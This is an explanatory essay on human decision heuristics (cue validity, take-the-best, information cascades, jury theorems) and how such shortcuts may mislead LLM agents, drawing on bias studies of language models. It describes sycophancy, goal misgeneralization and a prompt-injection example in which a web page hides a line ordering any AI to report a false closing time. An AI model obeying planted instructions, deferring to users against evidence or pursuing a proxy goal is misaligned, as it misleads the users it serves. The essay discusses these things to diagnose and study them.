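# Human shortcuts in language models and where they fail AI agents

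## Shortcuts, surroundings and models trained on human writing

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. Many now work as agents that search the web, buy things and run code for their users. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a small way such an agent could go wrong. The agent states a museum's closing time correctly, then runs a web search that returns a page listing a different time as "verified", and changes its answer. The search tool works as it should. The agent makes the mistake by doing what a careful person might do, which is to look the matter up and defer to a source that seems more reliable.

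People take this shortcut all the time, and it mostly works. Someone who sees "verified" beside a museum's opening hours is probably right to believe it, since people who write the word have usually checked something. The same is mostly true of choosing the busy restaurant over the empty one, or this year's timetable over last year's. These habits work because of the conditions in which people use them. A language model that learned them from human writing would also use them where conditions may differ, such as on a web page whose author typed "verified" because agents react to the word, or in a discussion among twenty copies of the same model. The question is when these shortcuts still work for an AI agent, when they fail, and what its builders can do about the failures.

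### Heuristics and cues

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses some of the available information and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, include both conscious and unconscious processes, so the term covers a rule on a printed card as well as a habit that a person could not describe. The information a heuristic uses consists of cues, which are observable features, such as a review count or a job title, used to judge something that cannot be observed directly. The agent in the museum example cannot watch the doors close, but it can use the word "verified" as a cue.

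*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) opens with a medical case taken from the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues. A hospital has to sort heart attack patients into high and low risk. The doctor first checks the patient's systolic blood pressure. If it is below 91, the patient is high risk and the doctor checks nothing else. Otherwise, the doctor looks at age, and a patient under 62.5 is low risk. For older patients, the doctor also checks whether the heart is beating unusually fast. If it is, the patient is high risk.

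This rule never weighs one answer against another, and it treats a 63-year-old patient the same as a 90-year-old. Breiman and colleagues nevertheless found it more accurate than some complex statistical methods. Todd and Gigerenzer caution that such a tree is easy to use but can be hard to build. Someone had to work through data on earlier patients to learn which questions to ask and in what order, and the tree will stay accurate only while new patients resemble those earlier ones.

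### Two schools

Psychologists have studied heuristics in two traditions, which disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The older one began with Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*. They argued that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones, which is generally useful but sometimes leads to severe and systematic errors. In their first example, people judge an object to be closer the more sharply they see it. This rule has some validity because farther objects in any one scene do look more blurred, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

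To show that a judgment is wrong, this school needs a standard of correctness, and it takes the standard from logic and probability theory. In one of its best-known experiments, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer and not a lawyer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a random sample of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, fixes how far apart the two groups' answers should be:

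odds of engineer = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer)

The second factor depends only on the sketch, so it cancels when we divide the first group's odds by the second's, leaving (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. For every sketch, the first group's odds should have been more than five times the second's, but the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch to read. When they were given a sketch written to contain no relevant information, they judged the chance to be about one half whatever the proportions were. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by resemblance, which does not depend on how many engineers there are.

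The second school developed in the 1990s around Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group in Berlin. Its central idea, ecological rationality, is that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares heuristics to the ways birds catch insects. Some birds catch them in the air and others pick them off plants. Picking works better where there are many insects on the plants and few in the air, and it would be odd to call either technique rational without knowing where the bird lives. Todd and Gigerenzer therefore judge a heuristic by how well it works in the world with the time and information available, rather than by whether it agrees with the laws of probability.

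They also dispute some of the older school's findings. In *The rationality wars*, a history of the dispute he took part in, Gigerenzer (2024) points out that the experimenters had made up the engineer and lawyer sketches instead of drawing them at random. When Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the study and let people draw from a real urn, the neglect of proportions largely disappeared. On this reading, the original results don't simply show that people are bad at probability, because the subjects had little reason to take the written puzzle's key assumption of random drawing seriously. The objection has some force for research on language models too, since a model receives every problem as a written description, and an experimenter can easily mistake a sensible reading of an artificial text for a bias.

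According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kahneman and Tversky thought the disagreement was largely a matter of words, while Gigerenzer regards it as a dispute about what good reasoning is. Both sides accept that heuristics are biased, in the sense that they lean systematically in one direction, but they disagree about whether this is a defect. Some of the ecological school's heuristics seem to take little effort only if we ignore the work of finding out which cues to trust. Critics also say the school still relies on the standards of consistency and optimization that it claims to abandon.

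Much of this can be set aside for an agent looking up a museum's closing time, because the time is a matter of fact and both schools would call the revised answer an error. They would disagree about what to repair. If the rule is at fault, the natural remedy is to train it out of the model. If the rule is reasonable but applied in the wrong surroundings, training it out could do harm wherever it still works, and it may be better to change the surroundings or teach the model to recognise where the rule works. The haze example comes from the first school but fits the second diagnosis, because judging distance by sharpness is reasonable until the weather changes.

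The ecological school traces this way of thinking to Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the reasoning of creatures with limited knowledge and computing power. Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind with its limits and the other is the structure of its environment. In a 1972 passage quoted in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, Allen Newell and Simon wrote that a theory of thinking that examines only one of them will not predict behavior, just as scissors "cannot cut paper without two blades". *A double-edged metaphor*, by Petracca, finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work. The version relevant here is about the match between mind and environment, while the other two lean toward one or the other.

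### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict text from a huge corpus of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The penalty for each token is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is largest when the model gave that token very little probability. The program repeats this process trillions of times.

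Language models are trained to predict what a person wrote next, which need not be true or wise. A model can better continue a sentence such as "The restaurant was completely empty, so we" if it has learned something about how people react to empty restaurants. Human writing is full of people trusting doctors, following crowds and throwing out old guidebooks. It is at least plausible that a model that learns to predict such writing also learns the habits behind it, much as the builders of the heart attack tree extracted three questions from data on earlier patients.

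Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models compare answers, and reward it for completing tasks whose results a program can check. This stage can weaken a shortcut, strengthen it or create a new one. Kumar and Chopra note that developers increasingly use post-training to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. But developers also train models to rely on search results and tool output, so a model could learn to disagree with a user who is wrong and still accept false claims from a web page.

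A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so information specific to the current task must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and anything that has come back from the outside world.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing, buying, running code or messaging other agents. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and turns its text into action. In the museum example, the model writes a search request. The harness runs the search, puts the results into the context window and runs the model again. The model may then write another search request or an answer. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

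Much therefore depends on how the harness and its tools word things. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answers questions about a historical archive. The researchers gave it the same twenty documents from 1920 under two different headings. In one heading, the search had found 20 documents. In the other, these were the first 20 of 4,772, and the remaining 4,752 were not on the list. Under the first heading, the model told the user that the search had found 20 documents. A human archivist might have looked at the shelves and wondered whether there were more, but the model had only the heading and the list.

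The context window is thus the agent's view of its surroundings. The developer, the user, the makers of the tools and whoever put up the web pages all write parts of it. Simon warned that part of what we call the environment can lie inside the organism's own skin. The harness presents a similar difficulty, since we can count it as part of the agent or part of its environment. In practice the builders control the harness, so they can use it to improve the fit between shortcut and surroundings without retraining the model.

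### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble can be put as four premises.

1. A shortcut succeeds or fails according to how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it.
2. Language models acquire shortcuts that resemble human ones, in large part from human writing.
3. Agents work in environments where the cues behind those shortcuts are less valid, meaning that they point to the right answer less often, than in the settings that the writing came from.
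4. The errors that result are common and costly enough to matter.

The first three premises together predict mismatch, which means using a heuristic in an environment where its cue is much less valid than it was where the heuristic was learned. The fourth is a reason to spend money on mismatch. Someone could accept any one of these premises and reject the next.

The first is the least contentious, but a strict reader of Tversky and Kahneman might object that some human shortcuts are poor rules nearly everywhere. A model that copied those shortcuts would copy their flaws too, and a change of surroundings would explain little about its failures.

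The second premise claims that models' shortcuts resemble human ones and that they come from human writing. The claim about origins is harder to establish. If a model defers to the word "verified", the habit may come from millions of pages on which people did the same. It may also come from post-training that taught the model to rely on its tools, or from how an experimenter phrased the question. The behavior would look similar in each case, but the remedy could be quite different. Resemblance also doesn't show what happens inside the model. Todd and Gigerenzer intended their heuristics to describe artificial systems as well as living ones, but a rule can accurately describe a system's choices without being the procedure the system follows.

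The third premise is more about the world than about models, and it will be true only in some places. A museum's own website is as good a guide for an agent as for a tourist. But other cues may become less reliable for agents. Anyone can type "verified" on a page, and the incentive to do so grows with the number of agents that respond to it. Agreement between sources may also become a weaker cue. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that several sources of a given quality predict better when they are independent than when they overlap, although people feel more confident when their sources all agree. Twenty copies of one model share the same weights, so their agreement may be little better as evidence than the opinion of one copy.

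As for the fourth, a wrong closing time wastes somebody's trip. An agent that pays invoices or changes software could do more harm if it were as ready to revise a correct answer, particularly if no person reviewed the result. How serious the problem is depends on how often such errors get past the checks around an agent, and on how the agent would behave otherwise. An agent that disregarded every page containing the word "verified" would keep the right time in Kumar and Chopra's example, but it would send people to a closed museum after the museum changed its hours.

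## When a shortcut fits its surroundings

How much an agent should trust the word "verified" depends on how often the pages that use it are right, which we can in principle count.

### Cue validity and take-the-best

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the standard formula for the validity of a cue:

v = C / (C + W)

Here C is the number of right inferences the cue leads to and W is the number of wrong ones. We leave out cases where the cue favors neither option. Suppose we collect 100 pairs of web pages that disagree about a museum's closing time, with one right page in each pair. In 40 pairs, both pages carry the word "verified" or neither does, so we set those pairs aside. In the other 60, the page with the word is right 45 times and wrong 15 times. The validity of "verified" is then 45/60, or 0.75. A cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than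 a coin toss, and below 0.5 we would do better to believe the page without it.

The same cue can be valid for one question and useless for another. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of Swiss cities in *Homo Heuristicus*. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it has more inhabitants, and this cue has a validity of 0.86. For judging how far the cities are from Interlaken, its validity is 0.51. In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition when they judged population, but only 54% did when they judged distance. Selective reliance means following a cue where it is valid and ignoring it where it is not. The participants did this far from perfectly, but they did not just apply a fixed habit.

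Most decisions offer several cues, and a simple heuristic called take-the-best uses them one at a time. It has three rules:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that favors one option over the other.
3. Choose the option that this cue favors.

Suppose we want to know which of two towns is larger. Our cues are a football team in the top division (validity 0.9), a university (0.8) and a mainline railway station (0.7). Neither town has a top team, so we move on to the next cue. Town A has a university and town B does not, so we choose A and stop, without finding out that only B has a station.

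Ignoring the later cues often makes no difference to the choice. A more thorough rule would give each cue a weight and add them up. If the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, so both rules choose the same town. If the weights are nearly equal, two later cues can outweigh an earlier one, and the rules may choose different towns. Gigerenzer reports a survey of 51 real data sets by Özgür Şimşek. In half of them, either steeply falling weights or one option's clear lead on the cues guaranteed the same choice from both rules in at least 90% of the comparisons.

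### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

The ecological school also makes the stronger claim that a rule can predict better because it leaves information out. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 earlier studies in which Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression more closely fitted the data used to build the models, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately.

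The explanation starts from a formula for the error of a prediction:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

When a method learns separately from many samples of the same environment, its bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance is how widely its predictions scatter from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an average squared error of 5 (2² + 1) plus noise. A method with no bias but a variance of 9 has an error of 9 plus noise, so the biased method is the better choice.

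Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented year of daily temperatures. The true pattern is a cubic curve, and each model is fitted to only 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve is biased because it cannot bend enough to match the true pattern. It still predicts better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which is flexible enough to match the pattern exactly but also fits the noise in the readings.

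Take-the-best reduces variance mainly by ignoring how cues relate to one another, because estimating those relations from a small sample adds a lot of variance. When Gigerenzer and Brighton tested a version that used these relations, its accuracy on city populations fell to about the level of more complex methods. But that version beat take-the-best in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and steeply falling weights. Take-the-best had no bias there, so ignoring information can fail even where conditions look favorable.

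There are two reasons to be careful about applying this argument to language models. First, the simple sum holds when we measure error by its square. Bias and variance combine differently when every miss counts the same, as in a choice between two closing times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality. The formula therefore helps explain why a crude rule can do better, but not by how much. Second, variance shrinks as data grow, so a model trained on trillions of words has less need of crude rules than a person with a few dozen experiences, at least on subjects its training covered well. However, *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) cites work in which simple heuristics compare well with machine learning even where data are plentiful. An agent visiting an unfamiliar website also has only a small sample to work from,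 however much text its model was trained on.

### Conditions for three social shortcuts

Following the majority is the social shortcut with the best-developed theory. The Marquis de Condorcet published the founding theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form. If a group chooses between two answers, and each judge independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and about 98% in a group of 25. If the judges are worse than chance, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. When each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right only 32% of the time.

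Independence is hard to secure, because even judges who never speak to each other may have read the same mistaken report and so make the same errors. Suppose the available evidence is sound on nine questions out of ten, and each judge answers those correctly 75% of the time. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right only 25% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A very large crowd will get nearly all of the questions with sound evidence right and nearly all of the others wrong, so its reliability levels off at 90% however many judges join.

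Deferring to experts depends on a different link, the one between credentials and accuracy. The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgment is evidence for a claim only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. Most people can't check this directly, so they use a cue such as a degree or a job title. The cue works as long as most people who display it earned it, which requires that the effort and risk of faking it outweigh the gain.

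Forgery lowers a certificate's validity. Suppose that people with a genuine certificate give the right answer 90% of the time, and people with a fake one do so 20% of the time because they usually profit from the wrong answer. The certificate's validity is then 0.9 when there are no fakes, 0.55 when half of the certificates are fake, and 0.5 when four in seven are. A medical degree takes years to earn and is hard to fake in front of colleagues, but anyone can type "reviewed by a doctor" on a web page in seconds, and an agent may have little other evidence.

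The philosopher Kim Sterelny saw this as a general weakness of simple heuristics, which he argued do well against nature but will fail against competitors and liars. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, respond with a computer tournament that pitted ten strategies against each other in 969 kinds of environment. They argue that simple rules can be especially robust when opponents are hard to predict, since the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution to such games, is optimal only if the other player also follows it. This answers only part of Sterelny's objection. The players met in one-shot games with randomly drawn payoffs, so they couldn't learn which cue an opponent relied on and then fake it.

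Preferring the newest source makes sense if the world changes and the dates are honest. Suppose a museum closes at either five or six. Its official page was 95% likely to be right when it was written, some time ago, and a blog post from today is 80% likely to be right. Let *c* be the chance that the museum has switched from one time to the other since then. The official page is right today if it was right and nothing changed, or if it was wrong and the change happened to make it right:

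0.95(1 − *c*) + 0.05*c* = 0.95 − 0.9*c*

This drops below 0.80 when *c* is more than one in six. The agent should trust the old official page if the museum rarely changes its hours, but the blog if the hours change with the seasons.

A false date can change which source is more likely to be right. At *c* = 0.3, the official page has a 68% chance of being right today, and an honestly dated blog post has an 80% chance. If the post is as old as the official page and the blogger has just changed its date, its chance is 62%.

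Some recency rules work very well. Experienced managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is gone for good. In a study Gigerenzer describes, this rule predicted future purchases more accurately than a statistical model that used much more information. The rule fits its surroundings because a firm's sales records have reliable dates and customers do drift away. Imitating the majority, by contrast, suits an environment that is stable or changes slowly, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton. Just after a museum changes its hours, most pages will still give the old ones, and the newest page may be the only one that is right.

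### Five peers who disagree

An agent must choose between two closing times, five o'clock and six o'clock. Its own work has left it 80% sure of five, or odds of 4 to 1. Five peers, each right 70% of the time, then all answer six.

A peer answers six with probability 0.7 if six is correct and with probability 0.3 if five is correct. One such answer is therefore evidence for six at odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3 to 1. If the peers are independent, we multiply by this factor once for each of them:

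(7/3)⁵ = 16,807/243 ≈ 69

The evidence is about 69 to 1 against the agent and 4 to 1 in its favor. Dividing 69 by 4 gives odds of about 17 to 1 for six, so the agent should switch.

Now suppose the peers are five copies of one model and have in effect made one judgment and reported it five times. The last four reports add nothing to the first, so the evidence for six is 7/3 to 1. The agent's odds for five were 4 to 1 and are now 12/7 to 1, which leaves it about 63% sure. It should keep its answer, with less confidence.

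The agent only needs to know whether the five answers reflect at least two separate judgments. Two would outweigh the 4 to 1 odds implied by its 80% confidence, because (7/3)² is about 5.4, but one would not. This assumes that the 80% is accurate. If agents that report 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the true odds are 1.5 to 1, and even a single judgment shared by all five peers should outweigh the agent's own. The calculation also assumes that the agent's evidence is separate from theirs. If everyone read the same page, the agent has already counted part of what the peers know.

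Philosophers have argued over how strictly to discount people who repeat one another. Alvin Goldman criticized the idea that a novice faced with disagreeing experts should "go by the numbers". Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea, but argues that the general principle about non-independent opinions behind Goldman's case is not always true. Repeating an answer adds no evidence only if the copying is blind. Suppose instead that a second peer checks the first one's answer, always repeats it if it is right, and repeats it half the time if it is wrong. This repetition doubles the odds, bringing the evidence for six to 14/3, or about 4.7 to 1, which is just enough to make the agent switch.

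### Information cascades

People often decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. Two papers from 1992 worked out what happens then.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private signal, such as a tip from a friend, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals favor B, but the person whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's signal, which cancels her own, so she relies on what everyone knows and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whichever signal she had. He is therefore in the same position she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A,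 although nearly all of the private evidence favored B.

Banerjee argues that following others can be rational for each person and still produce an inefficient result for the group. People who follow others do not reveal their own evidence, which later people could have used.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a sequence goes wrong. They say a cascade occurs when someone does best to follow the people ahead regardless of their own information. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worth adopting. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced. If the first two people make the same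 choice, the third should copy them whatever signal he or she has, and so should everyone afterward.

When *p* is 0.7, there is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after only two people. Their formula gives an endless line of people about a 25% chance of ending up in the wrong cascade, which is only slightly better than the 30% chance that one person deciding alone would be wrong. A majority of 25 independent judges with equally accurate signals would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

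Suppose the five peers answered in turn, as in this model, so that the last three followed the first two. If six is correct, the chance that the first two both answer six is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that the second peer has the opposite signal but picks six on a coin flip. If five is correct, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.195. The ratio is about 3.1 to 1, and it would be the same for five hundred peers, so the agent should keep its answer.

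The same five answers can therefore mean very different things:

| How the peers came to agree | Evidence for their answer | Agent's remaining confidence in its own |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 69 to 1 | 5% |
| Separately, with evidence that misleads everyone on one question in ten | 8.7 to 1 | 32% |
| In turn, each seeing the earlier answers | 3.1 to 1 | 57% |
| As copies making one shared judgment | 2.3 to 1 | 63% |

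Cascades start easily, but they also break easily because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a small amount of new public information can turn the whole group around. They also compare their model with one in which people see each other's signals as well as their choices. In that version, evidence keeps accumulating, and a long enough run of opposing signals will correct an early mistake. This is a reason for agents in a group to pass on what they found along with what they concluded, and to give their answers before seeing anyone else's. Whether language models herd like the people in these models is a matter for experiments.

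### Telling mismatch apart from other failures

To call an error a mismatch, we need to show that the agent's choice depended on a cue that was valid in the environment where the agent learned to use it but is much less valid in the environment where the agent used it. One wrong answer isn't enough evidence, since a cue with a validity of 0.9 is wrong one time in ten even where the agent learned it. The harm also depends on what the agent would have done without the cue. If a cue's validity falls from 0.9 to 0.75, an agent that would otherwise guess should still follow it, but an agent whose own answers are right 80% of the time should not.

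Several other failures can produce the same wrong closing time, and they call for different repairs.

A bias in the logical sense is a departure from a rule of logic or probability. We could ask the agent how likely the museum is to be open on Monday, and then how likely it is to be open on Monday with free entry. If the agent gives the second a higher probability, it is wrong whatever its surroundings, because every Monday with free entry is also a Monday when the museum is open. A mismatch, by contrast, involves a rule that does well elsewhere, and the agent's probabilities may be consistent. Statistical bias, a term in the formula for prediction error, is different from both and can be worth having.

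Sycophancy depends on who holds the opinion. Suppose the user tells the agent that the museum closes at six, and the agent abandons its correct answer of five. To test for sycophancy, we keep the claim and the evidence the same but attribute the claim to a stranger on a travel forum. If the agent now stays with five, it was yielding to the user. Sycophancy can also be a shortcut applied outside the setting where it works. Users are usually right about their own plans and preferences, so a model might learn to defer to them there and carry the habit over to museum hours, where they know less.

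In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user or developer. For example, a page might contain a hidden line ordering any AI system to report six o'clock as the closing time. For the test, we replace the order with a plain statement that six is the verified closing time. An agent that changes its answer only for the order has an injection problem. If the statement also changes the answer, the agent is treating a worthless cue as evidence while still pursuing the user's goal, and filtering instructions out of web pages would not fix that.

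Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behavior in training. For example, if developers rewarded the agent for correct closing times but checked its answers against pages marked "verified", it could have learned to match those pages instead of finding the truth. To test for this, we can show the agent proof that the website adds the label automatically and that the museum closes at five. If it then reports five, its goal was sound and it had trusted the label too much. If it answers five when asked which time is true but still reports six when it does the task, its goal is more likely the problem.

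### The objection that any behavior fits somewhere

An obvious objection is that for almost any behavior, however foolish, we can imagine an environment where it would succeed. An agent that always believes the longest web page would do well if careful people wrote at length and liars wrote briefly. If we can choose the environment after seeing the behavior, we can call every success a fit and every failure a mismatch without explaining either.

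The ecological school has made the same complaint about its rivals. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that psychologists used the word "representativeness" to explain both why people expect black after a run of red at roulette and why they expect a basketball player who has scored several times to score again. These expectations are opposites, so a label that explains both rules nothing out. But related approaches can have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, rational analysis, which explains behavior as the best solution to a problem set by the environment. When the behavior doesn't match the predicted solution, one traditional response is to change the description of the problem.

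To answer this objection, researchers must specify the environment and the cue's validity in advance. Gigerenzer calls fitting a model to data after the fact a key vice in studies of rationality. He asks for exact models of heuristics, tests against competing models and predictions about data that weren't used to build the model. For the museum agent, researchers would first sample the kinds of pages it will visit and count how often "verified" marks the right time. An agent that always follows a cue with validity *v* will be wrong with probability 1 − *v*, so it should err in 10% of cases when the validity is 0.9 and in half when it is 0.5. If its errors don't follow this pattern, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A rival explanation, such as that the agent adopts whatever it read last, would predict different errors on the same pages.

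This answers the objection in principle, but choosing the environment still takes some judgment. One researcher might sample museums' own websites and another might sample travel blogs, and they would get different validities for the same word. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist whose work influenced the ecological school, argued that experimenters should draw their test situations from the surroundings in which a creature lives. For an agent in use, we can do this fairly well by sampling from the pages it visits. It is much harder for the environment where the agent learned its habits, because outsiders usually can't inspect everything that went into a model's training. By building test environments and setting a cue's validity themselves, researchers can learn whether a model relies on the cue selectively, but not where it picked up the habit.

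## Whether models take their shortcuts from human text

The second premise was that models acquire human-like shortcuts, in large part from human writing. Experimenters can check whether the shortcuts are human-like by giving models and people the same questions. To find out where the shortcuts come from, they have to work out what behavior each possible source would produce and look for cases where the expected behaviors differ.

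### Four explanations

If a model reads that most visitors to a town eat at restaurant A and then recommends A, it might do so for at least four reasons.

A model that takes a human shortcut might be imitating the people described in its training text. For example, an agent that allows three days for a job it can finish in ten minutes may be repeating estimates that people wrote about their own work. If imitation is the cause, the model should copy people's choices even when those choices don't indicate which option is better.

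The model might be sensibly inferring that the visitors know something about the food. If so, it should follow a large sample more readily than a small one and ignore choices that reveal nothing about the food.

A model might have picked up the shortcut from reward training, the part of post-training that usually follows instruction tuning on examples of good answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that it scores highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that if the people comparing answers are biased, the reward model learns their bias and the language model then learns it from the reward model. If the shortcut comes from reward training, it should be weak or absent after pretraining and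 grow during reward training.

The cause might instead be the network's design, or architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which might favor whatever comes first. This could explain why a model prefers the first restaurant on a list, but not why it prefers the busiest one. An effect caused by architecture should appear even in a network never trained on human prose.

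Several of these causes can work together. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep many of the biases of the pretrained models they are built on, so a bias that a model picks up in reward training may still come from pretraining text.

### Early tests on GPT-3.5

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues gave nearly identical questions to human volunteers and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. In one, they had to think of a random number, judge whether a bartender in Memphis owned more or fewer books than that, and then estimate how many he owned. GPT-3.5's estimates averaged 21 books when the random number had to be between 10 and 20, and 106 when it had to be between 100 and 200. People's estimates averaged 23 and 81.

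Suri and colleagues offer three possible explanations for such results. First, patterns in language may be enough to produce these effects in models, and perhaps partly in people too. Second, language may produce the effects in models, while in people it only triggers other processes, such as saving effort. Third, the model may have formed abstract concepts like the ones behind the human effects. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

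The resemblance was also looser in some tests than in others. One question described a woman reading in a café and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The second cannot be more likely, but GPT-3.5 chose it 18 times out of 20, compared with 10 out of 20 for people. This doesn't rule out imitation, because models often run on settings that favor their most likely answer, which can turn a modest human tendency into a nearly unanimous one. This may partly explain why models can be more sensitive than people to nudges.

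Famous puzzles are poor tests of whether models take their shortcuts from human text. GPT-3.5 at first failed the best-known question of this type, about a bank teller named Linda. Suri described the failure in a widely read social media post, and the next day the model answered correctly. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had used human feedback to correct the model's answer.

*Machine intuition* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) avoided this problem with newly written puzzles. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3.5 subtracted 40 from 200 and answered $160. It gave the tempting wrong answer to 87% of 150 such puzzles, compared with 59% for people in earlier research on the original puzzles.

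Hagendorff and colleagues also asked questions with a false assumption, such as which museum exhibits Michelangelo's *Mona Lisa*. GPT-3.5 accepted the assumption in 72% of these, although its answers to separate questions showed that it had the information needed to spot every mistake. They suggest that people rarely answer a question by challenging it, so the training text contained few examples of this. If so, the model learned a convention of human conversation rather than a human error of reasoning.

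As early as 2022, Hagendorff and colleagues raised a question of ecological rationality when they described their puzzles as "hostile" test environments, because the puzzles are designed to provoke mistakes. A test made up only of exceptions cannot show how well a habit works elsewhere. Subtracting one price from another, for example, gives the right answer to many everyday questions about money. They nevertheless expected similar mistakes outside the laboratory.

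They later found that these errors weakened or vanished in ChatGPT models, according to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). The early work can therefore be read as evidence that models trained on human text acquire human errors, or that such errors were a passing phase. The second reading is too optimistic as a general claim, because Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight human biases and found answers consistent with the bias in 18% to 57% of cases.

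### Pretraining or instruction tuning

Researchers can find out when a bias arises by comparing a pretrained model with its tuned version. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for three biases, including the certainty effect, the tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. In the control version, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other version, the chances were 80% and 100%. The bias score is the share of answers favoring the $3,000 option in that version minus the share in the control.

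The pretrained GPT-3 scored 0, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had reward training scored 0.67. The scores of Mistral, an open model, rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Tuning also made models more likely to judge an argument by whether they believed its conclusion. Results for the third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

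However, a model can also score zero because it doesn't understand the question and picks at random. Tuning could therefore create a bias or just make the model competent enough to show one it already had.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, members of the same group, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of over a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each set separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, because chance in training also affects a model's biases.

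The researchers then scored every tuned model on 32 biases and measured how much the scores differed between models. Models tuned on the same instruction data should have similar scores if the biases came from that data, whereas models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
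|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

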